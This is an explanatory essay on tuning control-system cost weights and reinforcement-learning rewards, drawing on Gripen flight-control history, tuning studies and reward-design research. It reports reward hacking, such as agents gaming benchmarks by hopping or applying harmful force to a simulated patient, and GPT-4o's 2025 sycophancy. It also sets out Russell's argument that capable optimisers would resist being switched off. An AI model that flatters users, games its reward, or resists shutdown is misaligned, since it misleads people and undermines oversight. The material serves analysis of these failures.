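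A margin calculated for a linear system does not cover this situation. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, give 45° as the typical phase margin for flight control in a modern unstable fighter like the Gripen. They explain that the extra lag drastically reduces the margins once the control surfaces reach their maximum speed. The US National Academies describe the onset of such oscillations as "cliff-like", so a pilot may not get the warning that a gradual loss of control would give.

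The control software had passed its validation. Saab had fully tested an earlier edition, R9:10. The last two editions before the crash, R9:12 and R9:13, changed only constants, so they received limited tests and an unscripted simulator session with a test pilot. Statens haverikommission did not blame the new constants, and found that every Gripen had the same flaw. But it suggested examining whether such changes needed fuller validation, because making many of them could have unexpected effects.

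During simulations leading up to R9:13, a test engineer had already found the weakness, a low stability margin in one flight condition, and had stalled the simulated aircraft with a few full stick movements. A test pilot reproduced the stall with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient. Someone then closed the report by ticking "No action". A review group called for further analysis, but nobody filed the problem report that could have led to a software change.

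They assumed pilots would not normally move the stick in that way. The inquiry considered this reasonable, but thought Saab should have done a deeper analysis given what it already knew about control surfaces at their speed limit. Saab's own landing tests had shown that pilots consistently moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight. The display aircraft also differed from the validated configuration. It was more than 10% lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick could move 9° to each side instead of 7°. A warning light for overworked control surfaces came on only after the aircraft was out of control, and Saab had delayed all such warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms.

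The pilot had also exceeded the height and angle-of-attack limits set for the display. The inquiry nevertheless attributed the crash to the control system, which allowed commands that the control surfaces could not carry out in time. It had also found that deficiencies in the control system caused an earlier Gripen crash, in 1989, with the same pilot.

Saab later searched for dangerous manoeuvres more systematically. In *The Use of Desktop Simulations in the Carefree Manoeuvring Flight Test Program*, Tormalm and Bergström (2000) describe tests that began in 1995 and used extreme pilot inputs. There were too many combinations of manoeuvre, speed, altitude and external load to fly, so engineers ran batches of simulations with full stick and pedal movements and picked the most critical cases for flight tests. In the development flights, they also raised the angle-of-attack limit above normal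 to see whether the control system could cope with large overshoots or faulty measurements. At the end of each series, test pilots flew air combat and aerobatic manoeuvres of their own choosing.

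## What objective guides automatic tuning?

When a computer adjusts the weights, it guides its search by scoring the resulting controllers on a criterion separate from the cost function. An engineer tuning by hand can judge by eye whether a simulated response is good enough. A program can test far more sets of weights, but it needs a formula, a list of targets or a person's answers to determine which controller is better.

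Automatic tuning therefore puts one optimisation problem inside another. If θ stands for the weights that the program may change, the two problems are:

Inner: K(θ) = the gains that minimise ∫ (xᵀQ(θ)x + uᵀR(θ)u) dt

Outer: find the θ that minimises S(K(θ))

Automatic tuning searches for weights whose controller scores well on the performance criterion S. Once the weights are chosen, solving the Riccati equation gives the controller almost instantly. Choosing the weights rarely has such a direct solution, so the program proposes weights, tests the resulting controller, records its score and proposes new weights. *AERO-LQG* (2025) applies this scheme to a four-rotor drone and stops the search when the score falls below a set tolerance.

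### A robot that balances a pole

In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) tuned a controller on a real humanoid robot, Apollo. The robot had to keep a pole upright by moving one hand back and forth with a seven-jointed arm. The state was the pole's angle and angular velocity and the hand's position and velocity. The input was the hand's acceleration.

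The score was a quadratic cost, averaged over a two-minute trial excluding the first 30 seconds. Its *performance weights* were 1 on the angle, 100 on the angular velocity, 10 on the hand's position, 200 on its velocity and 10 on its acceleration. The team weighted the velocities heavily because they wanted quiet motion. The LQR calculation used a second set, the *design weights*, which started equal to the performance weights and were the only weights the program changed.

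The program chose each trial using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimated score and an uncertainty for every possible set of weights. The uncertainty is small near weights the robot has already tried and large elsewhere. A method called Entropy Search then picked the trial expected to reveal the most about which weights give the lowest score, even if that trial was likely to go badly. Bad trials were acceptable in this experiment because the robot could stop when it reached a safety limit.

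The first experiment varied two design weights and improved the score by 31.9% after five initial trials and 20 more. For the second experiment, the team gave Apollo a pole twice as long but kept the model of the short one. The initial controller could not balance this pole, but 20 further trials produced one that could. A third experiment varied four weights, and its best controller, found after 46 trials, scored 31.7% better than the second experiment's.

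| | Weight on the pole's angular velocity | Weight on the hand's velocity | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 100 | 200 | | |
| Short pole, two design weights | 0.5 | 140 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| Long pole, two design weights | 162.5 | 0.5 | unstable | 0.059 |
| Long pole, four design weights | 187 | 0.25 | unstable | 0.040 |

The best design weights differ greatly from the performance weights. For the short pole, the program reduced the design weight on angular velocity to the lowest value allowed, although the performance weight was 200 times larger. For the long pole, it did the same to the design weight on the hand's velocity. The goal was the same quiet motion in both cases. With an exact model, the initial controller would already have been the best one, so the altered weights mostly compensate for errors in the model.

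The performance weights have to stay fixed. If the tuning program could change them too, it could lower the score by shrinking them, without changing how the robot moves.

Marco and colleagues searched over weights rather than gains for much the same reasons as engineers who tune by hand. Every LQR controller stabilises the model with good margins, so the program wastes no trials on controllers that fail even on the model. Some of the LQR controllers still failed on the real robot. Diagonal weights also leave fewer numbers to choose than a large gain matrix. This mattered little here because balancing Apollo's pole took only four gains, but the team expected it to matter for controlling a whole humanoid.

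The outer search is pointless if both levels use the same cost and the same model. Contrax's *How To Tune LQR Weights With Gradients*, a guide to a software library, tunes the weights for a system with the cart's dynamics. The score adds up squared position, squared velocity and 0.01 times the squared command over four simulated seconds. The program calculates how this score changes with each weight and takes 40 small steps in the direction that lowers it. The example demonstrates the software well, but solving the LQR once with weights 1, 1 and 0.01 would give almost the same controller.

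### Formulas and numerical targets

Most outer criteria measure something that the quadratic cost leaves out. Das, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *LQR Based Improved Discrete PID Controller Design*, admit that a second optimisation may look redundant, since every LQR controller is already optimal. But an optimal controller can still respond poorly, so they scored each one by

∫ (w₁te² + w₂u²) dt

where e is the error. Multiplying by the time t makes late errors count for more than early ones. They searched for Q and R with a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates (20 in this case), combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes.

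This formula can also miss what the customer wants. For the cart, starting at rest 1 m from the mark, the best weights under the formula with w₁ = w₂ = 1 are q₁ = 1.32, q₂ = 0 and r = 1. With these weights the cart would overshoot by 4 cm, so it hits the wall 2 cm beyond the mark. Changing w₁ and w₂ makes the cart faster or slower, but the best damping ratio is always 1/√2, so the overshoot stays at 4 cm and the cart still hits the wall. A better search algorithm would not help, and the engineer has to add overshoot to the formula.

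*TurboMPC* (2026) applies the same structure to a harder problem. It tunes the Q and R of a racing car's predictive controller in more than 256 simulated trials, using a separate reward that penalises runs that end early. A baseline controller followed its reference commands so closely that it braked at every turn, even when the car could have gone faster. The tuned controller puts less weight on following those commands and drives closer to the limit of the tyres' grip.

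*An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) reports a controller, found after 55 evaluations, that reduced the average pressure error in a simulated industrial process by 33% and the temperature error by 5.65%. It did so by moving the actuators more. They stayed within their limits, but the score measured only tracking errors, so it did not penalize the extra movement.

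Engineers can also set a separate numerical target for each requirement instead of adding everything into one total. Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An Approach to the LQG/LTR Design Problem with Specifications*, did this for a motor with an elastic shaft, using a controller that includes an estimator. No more than about 2% of a disturbance should remain at 1 Hz, and no more than about 13% at 7.5 Hz. The other two targets limited how much sensor noise reached the motor at 120 and 450 Hz. Their design weights were filters that emphasise some frequencies over others. They worked through 2,401 combinations of targets, and with filters of high enough order they could meet all four original targets almost exactly.

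But the resulting controller oscillated too much after a step, with a phase margin of only 15.1°, even though it met its specification. None of the four targets covered the frequencies in between, where the problem lay. Mahinzaeim and Mehran found the fault by looking at the controller's response, then loosened the two noise targets, which raised the phase margin to 35.2°.

### Choosing a point on the Pareto front

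A designer with several objectives can also postpone the choice between them. A controller is *Pareto-optimal* if no other controller does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and these controllers together form the *Pareto front*. Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair (2024), in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization*, study the case where every objective is a quadratic cost with its own matrices Qᵢ and Rᵢ. If the designer gives each objective a weight wᵢ, the total is

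Σ wᵢ(xᵀQᵢx + uᵀRᵢu) = xᵀ(Σ wᵢQᵢ)x + uᵀ(Σ wᵢRᵢ)u

This weighted sum is an ordinary LQR cost, so solving the Riccati equation gives the controller that minimises it. By a classical theorem, a stabilising controller is Pareto-optimal exactly when it minimises such a sum for some choice of weights. In many other problems, the Pareto front has non-convex parts that no weighted sum can reach. This does not happen with LQR because the attainable costs form a convex set when the problem is written in suitable variables.

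Tuning the weights therefore means choosing a point on the Pareto front. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights changes every objective by a proportionally small amount, so a designer can approximate the whole front by solving the LQR problem for a finite grid of weights. The guarantee gets weaker for controllers close to instability.

The front depends on which objectives the designer lists. Suppose the cart's designer lists only two, the integrals of p² and u². The table shows four controllers for a cart that starts at rest 1 m from the mark.

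| q₁, q₂, r | Integral of p² | Integral of u² | Distance past the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.01 | 0.34 | 11.2 | 4 cm |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 4 cm |
| 1, 0, 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 4 cm |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | none |

The first three controllers are on the Pareto front. The fourth is not, because the third has a smaller position error for the same control effort, but the fourth is the only one that does not hit the wall. If the designer adds the integral of v² as a third objective, the fourth controller joins the front. So does the useless controller that takes 50 minutes to reach the mark, since it also minimises a weighted sum of the three objectives. How well Pareto optimality narrows the choice depends on which objectives are included, and someone still has to choose a point on the front.

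That choice can follow a fixed rule. Das, Pan and Das (2016), in *Multi-objective LQR with Optimum Weight Selection to Design FOPID Controllers*, used a genetic algorithm to find trade-offs between tracking error and changes in the control signal, and based their tuning rules on the median solution. The median is convenient, but it is not based on what the user of a particular machine would prefer.

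### A person's pairwise choices

People can often tell which of two controllers they prefer without being able to write down a formula. *Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) describes a tuning method based on such preferences. A program proposes settings for a predictive controller, simulates the result and shows it to a person, who chooses between it and the best result so far. The program estimates a scoring function from these choices, then proposes new settings that are either predicted to score well or far from any already tried.

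The first test was a simulated chemical reactor with three settings to tune, including one cost weight. Zhu judged the results, making 49 comparisons between 50 experiments. As a baseline, the team wrote a scoring formula and had a program minimise it in another 50 experiments. The two controllers performed similarly, but the second set of 50 experiments doesn't include the several rounds of trial and error the team needed to construct a formula that matched Zhu's preferences.

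In the second test, a simulated car had to stay in its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. Zhu had written guidelines on comfort, speed and distance, and when they conflicted, she chose whichever result looked safer. In one comparison, she accepted slightly rougher steering because the car in the other result moved sideways enough to risk entering another lane. The method found a satisfactory controller after 49 comparisons. The team tried several scoring formulas for this task, but none was suitable.

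The only judge in both simulations was an author, so they do not show how well the method works for other people. The method assumes that the judge has a roughly consistent underlying preference, although it tolerates some contradictory answers. A later version, *C-GLISp* (2021), also lets the judge reject results as infeasible or unsatisfactory.

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, fit a quadratic cost that predicts which of two motions a person will prefer, and the controller then minimises this cost while running. Their tests used formulas instead of a person to choose between motions. When the formula was also quadratic, a controller trained on 1,000 comparisons had an average cost only 1.3% above that of a controller with the true weights, although the learned matrices did not necessarily resemble the true ones.

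The results were less reliable when the simulated judge preferred whichever motion settled sooner. With 20 comparisons, the learned cost function predicted 90.6% of new choices correctly, against 83.2% for random weights. But the controller that minimised it typically took 16 time steps to settle, compared with 10 for random weights. With 1,000 comparisons, the typical settling time fell to 8 steps. A cost function that ranks existing motions well can still work badly when a controller minimises it, probably because this produces motions unlike those in the data. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a follow-up, chooses the comparisons more carefully so that people answer fewer questions.

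### Language models as tuners

Language models can do the engineer's tuning, but someone else usually supplies the criterion. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a language model examines simulated responses and adjusts the parameters of PID, MPC or LQR controllers to improve a written objective.

Shu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Numbers Beat Words*, tested whether this works better than older methods. Their main task was a simulated system of four tanks and two pumps, where the controller had to raise one water level while lowering another. Each pump mostly affects the level that one would expect the other to control. They tuned four gains directly, without an LQR, and scored each controller by its tracking error plus 0.75 times the total movement of the pumps.

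| Method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 22.7 |
| Classical tuning of each loop separately | 28.6 |
| Language model given only the scores | 29.7 |
| Language model given measurements and hints | 16.9 |
| The same, refined by a numerical optimiser | 12.0 |
| Gains fitted to data from one experiment, then refined | 11.1 |

The last method is decades old and uses no language model. Part of the language model's success came from an example in its instructions that happened to resemble the right answer. The models were open ones that a company could run on its own computers, so the result does not show what the strongest current models can do.

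*AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025) uses language models to judge the results as well. One model proposes gains, another critiques the simulated response, and others decide whether to continue. For a motor, the models stopped tuning after 27 rounds with an overshoot of 11%, although the controller had not met all its targets. For an inverted pendulum, the final controller had a mean squared error of 0.2531, against 0.2529 for an LQR design. For a ball on a beam, the final controller had a smaller error than an LQR with fixed weights, 0.050 against 0.055, but it overshot by about 12%. The target was under 5%, and the LQR did not overshoot.

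A language model may even suggest changing the targets. In an example from *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025), overshoot was 58.3% against a target of 10%. GPT-5 proposed relaxing the target for settling time. When that did not work, it pointed out that the design method could not directly limit overshoot, and recommended accepting the best available controller or extending the method. A human engineer might have given the same advice, but whoever commissioned the system should decide whether to accept it.

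### Does automation only move the fixed objective up a level?

The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes controller tuning as finding parameter values that optimise a given performance objective. This is accurate for a single search whose objective is written as a formula. If the formula leaves out an obstacle such as a wall, the search will not detect the omission.

Over a whole project, the outer objective usually changes too. Shu and colleagues chose their factor of 0.75 because it was the smallest value at which the best controller stopped driving the pumps back and forth between their extremes. Marco and colleagues restarted their four-weight search twice, partly to adjust the score they gave to unstable controllers. Mahinzaeim and Mehran changed their targets after seeing the step response. These engineers treated parts of the outer objective as tuning parameters,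 as others treat Q and R, and relied on their own judgement of the results.

The outer criterion can be much closer than the inner cost to what the engineer wants. It need not be quadratic, so it can include overshoot or settling time directly, and the tuning program can measure it on the real machine. But a program that tries hundreds of controllers may find one that scores well by exploiting a gap in the criterion, and an engineer who reads only the final score will not notice.

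When a person judges every comparison, nobody has to list all the requirements in advance. The judge can reject a car for swerving even if no formula includes swerving. But people can only judge what they see, and Zhu saw 15-second simulations with one other vehicle on the road, so her choices contained no information about how the car would behave in heavier traffic. After her last comparison, the controller kept the winning weights, and it would go on minimising the same cost even if her preferences changed.

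A person can keep some influence after the tuning ends. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a user asks in ordinary words for a different driving style, and a language model changes the cost weights of the car's controller. The model explains the intended change, then gives each weight as a whole number. The software rescales these numbers so that only their relative sizes matter. A user who dislikes how the car drives can ask for another change, but the language model chooses the weights.

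## Are rewards in machine learning tuned the same way?

Designers of machine-learning systems tune rewards much as control engineers tune weights. They train a system, watch what it does and change the reward if they dislike the result. The main difference is that a control engineer gets the exact optimum for each set of weights within seconds, while training takes much longer and may produce behaviour far from the best for the chosen reward.

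In reinforcement learning, the learner, or *agent*, receives a number as its reward after each step. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. The cart's designer could use −(q₁p² + q₂v² + ru²) as a reward and let an algorithm learn the gains from experience. The algorithm might find almost the same gains as the Riccati equation, or worse ones, so when a trained agent behaves badly, the designer has to work out whether the reward or the learning is at fault.

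### The two roles of a reward

A reward can express what the designer wants, and it can also serve as a parameter that shapes what the agent learns. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated these roles. They called the designer's own measure of success *fitness*, by analogy with evolution, and treated the reward as something to choose for its effect on fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states the choice as an optimisation:

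R* = the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from R, and F is the designer's measure of that history. The problem has the same two levels as automatic weight tuning, with a learning algorithm in place of the Riccati equation. If the designer's own measure is among the candidate rewards, the best candidate does at least as well as that measure.

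It can do much better, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) found in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their simulations, a bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, which form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer cares only about the number of worms eaten. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has searched.

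Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of two terms. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second, a novelty term, is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It is 0 if the bird took that action on the previous step and close to 1 if it has not done so for a long time.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
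|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| The designer's own measure | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the reward is the designer's measure, the bird eats about one worm and then usually gets stuck. Its model of the world predicts food where it has eaten before, but no worm can appear there until the bird eats one somewhere else. It would do better moving at random. With the best reward, the bird keeps searching the corridors systematically.

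As with Q and R, only the ratio of these two weights matters. The weight on a new experience is almost seven times the weight on a worm, but the designer doesn't value novelty at all. The weight on novelty makes up for the bird's poor memory.

An agent without such limitations gains nothing from a special reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. With eight steps or more, enough to reach food from anywhere on the grid, the designer's own measure worked as well as any other reward. With shorter plans, a different reward often helped a lot. They also gave the original task with hidden worms to an agent that kept track of the corridors it had searched. This agent ate about 55% more worms than the bird with the best reward. The robot Apollo's altered design weights helped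 in a similar way, by compensating for an inaccurate model.

The best reward also depends on how long the agent has to learn, even when the designer's objective stays the same. In another of Sorg's simulations, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it first carries a worm to the water. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that got almost all its score from worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it produced an agent that spent about 12,000 steps learning to catch fish and then lived on them.

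All this work assumes that the designer knows F. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) even adjusts the reward while the agent is running, but still towards the designer's goals. Sorg acknowledges that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. Someone might reward a self-driving car for arriving and penalise it for crashing, and then discover that it drives on the hard shoulder, which they hadn't penalised. Solving the optimal reward problem would not fix that, because the omission is in F itself.

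### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving and found that designers rarely separated the two roles. In at least 13 of the papers, designers rewarded driving habits, such as staying near the middle of the lane, as well as outcomes. This is called *reward shaping*. Recht has compared cost design in optimal control to it. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

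Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed received the higher total.

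This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1 km trip and loses 100 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 400 points, and staying parked earns none. A large enough penalty reverses the ranking but still implies an acceptable crash rate. If the car loses 50,000 points for a crash, which is what it earns in 50 km, driving still scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 km.

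Knox and colleagues worked out the implied crash rate for each of the nine rewards. None required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

These penalties may still have been useful for training. A car that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. If designers never write down the true penalty, they may leave the smaller one in the reward after the car becomes good enough to exploit it.

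Trial and error probably did some good as well. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the rewards these papers used, such as one that lets a car collect rewards for progress by circling forever. They thought designers had probably noticed any such behaviour and changed the reward.

### An experiment with 30 designers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards. The 30 participants, mostly graduate students, all had some training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent and could choose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings. The ten whose agents did best would receive a bonus.

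The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. The participants had to set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They could have used the score itself as the reward, with 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of them added other rewards or penalties. 93% tried at least two rewards, and the average was 4.1. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

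Sixteen of the 30 final rewards encoded the wrong task. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy for these rewards was not the best policy for the score. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The optimal policy under these values is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible, with the lowest reward for the worst state and the highest for the best. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that gets there earns about 10 points by eating for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty. It then loses about 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. Drinking earns 0.3 points on most steps and requires no walking.

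Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over time, which is what the algorithm maximises. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the wrong rewards. A control engineer would make a similar mistake by choosing Q and R after judging single moments of the cart's motion instead of simulating the whole response.

The other problem was *overfitting*, in which a reward suits one learning algorithm or its settings but works badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct at least when the food and water were close together. They tested all the rewards these participants had tried with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. One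 participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 over 5,000 episodes for one that scored 1,031. The tests didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the final rewards may have worked well in their original setups.

A larger comparison used 107 rewards that the participants had written. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. For most pairs of algorithms, a reward's rank with one had little or no correlation with its rank with the other.

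LQR weights can overfit only to the model and the tests, not to the algorithm, because every correct method of solving the Riccati equation gives the same gains. In reinforcement learning, the reward can also overfit to the algorithm, so a designer who switches to a better one may have to tune the reward again.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Marco and colleagues did this for the robot Apollo, with fixed performance weights and adjustable design weights. The experiment covered only one small task with a known correct score, and many real tasks have no such score to use for the first definition.

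### Language models as reward designers

Later research has tried to make reward design more systematic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours. It warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several methods in which a model writes rewards as computer code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, with diminishing gains.

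Many of these methods use a benchmark score to choose between rewards, so they depend on the quality of the benchmark. Of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and found that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

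Only two people rated the videos, but even without their ratings, the hopping programs show that the benchmark accepts the wrong behaviour. Defining the reward twice, as Booth and colleagues recommend, would not have helped, because the task itself was defined wrongly.

### Weighting reward signals for language models

Language models themselves usually go through reinforcement learning too. The model writes answers to a prompt, graders score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The graders may be simple programs, other language models or models trained on human ratings. Designers have to combine the scores into one number, and the simplest way is a weighted sum. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses

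r = λ₁ × correctness + λ₂ × length + λ₃ × format

where the length score is highest for answers of a chosen target length. Sometimes the range of each score acts as its weight. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains a model that uses software tools, and adds an alignment score from 0 to 3 to a format score from 0 to 2. It then subtracts a penalty if the model writes more than 400 tokens (short pieces of text) in one turn.

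Designers often start with a rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests weights of 2 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, because a harmful answer is much worse than a mediocre one. That reason supports giving safety the largest weight but doesn't explain the choice of 2. The guide also mentions a method that puts each score on a common scale before adding them, which solves the same problem as Bryson's rule.

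Others choose weights by comparing results, as control engineers do. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports tests of several weight ratios for the three parts of its safety reward: non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Heavily unequal weights such as 1:4:1 made training unstable, and 1:1:1 gave the best results on two safety benchmarks. That result is a reason to use equal weights, but it is no evidence that anyone considers the three qualities equally important.

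Designers also add new terms when they see behavior they dislike. During the training described in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), the model's answers kept getting shorter, which often made them less correct, so the designers added a term to discourage this.

A reward term that helps one model can harm another. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a penalty on long answers produced an accurate and fast model when the earlier stage of training had run for long enough. With the same penalty, training failed for a version that had not yet learned to give shorter correct answers. As with the bird, the best reward depends on the learner. *SAW* (2026) therefore changes the weights during training. In a test on tool use, the model learned the required format sooner, but its final scores were about the same as with other methods.

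A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Suppose safety has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1, with both scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | With a safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Risky | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.0 |

The weighted sum favours the risky answer. The reward in the last column, one of the alternatives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is helpfulness minus 10 times any shortfall below a safety score of 0.8. It favours the cautious answer, but the designer has to choose the threshold and the factor of 10. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies scores instead. Its format score is either 0 or 1, so a badly formed answer gets no reward, however safe or helpful it is.

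### GPT-4o and flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a change in the reward. The company explains that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shape the trained model's behaviour.

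The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Other changes in the update were meant to make better use of users' past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

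For example, suppose the main signal puts a frank answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.2 points towards flattery. Any one change alone leaves the frank answer 0.3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release checks included no specific test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

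The user trials were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will do well on both the trials and the reward signal. A control engineer who checks overshoot separately from the quadratic cost has a more independent test.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give testers' impressions more influence and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

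OpenAI also planned to change the reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose response appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

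## Does weight tuning answer the critique of fixed objectives?

Weight tuning answers only part of the critique. It shows that people can work safely with a wrong objective if they judge the results themselves and can change the objective. But they do this judging and changing before the controller goes into service, and the critique is mainly about machines that are already running.

### Russell's argument

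The critique comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a *standard model* in which people build optimising machines and then give them objectives. The model extends well beyond AI. Control theorists design systems "for everything from jumbo jets to insulin pumps", and Russell describes these systems as minimising a cost function, which typically measures some deviation from the desired behaviour. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) also states that "Control theorists minimize cost functions", and lists operations researchers, statisticians and economists alongside them.

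The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines in the standard model optimise a fixed objective that people supply.
2. Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A sufficiently capable machine that optimises a wrong objective will do harm, and will take steps to stop people from interfering.
4. Machines should therefore pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what these are, and should learn about them from what people do.

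Russell explains in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a machine will fail at almost any objective if someone switches it off, so a capable machine will prevent that. Premise 3 therefore does not assume that machines have a survival instinct. Russell calls the standard model "simply bad engineering".

Russell traces the worry to a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, whose work in the 1940s is part of the early history of the regulator problem. Wiener warned that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" need to be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Weight tuners can interfere whenever they like, so the warning does not obviously apply to them.

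Russell also considers the standard model acceptable when people can correctly specify all the relevant objectives within the machine's scope of action.

### The objection from practice

Control engineers could answer that Russell has described their mathematics but not how they work, since they have never treated the cost function as final. Reynolds and Rynaski said in 1962 that their real criterion was judgement, and Friedland tells students much the same in his textbook. The cart was always meant to meet its customer's specifications, not to minimise J.

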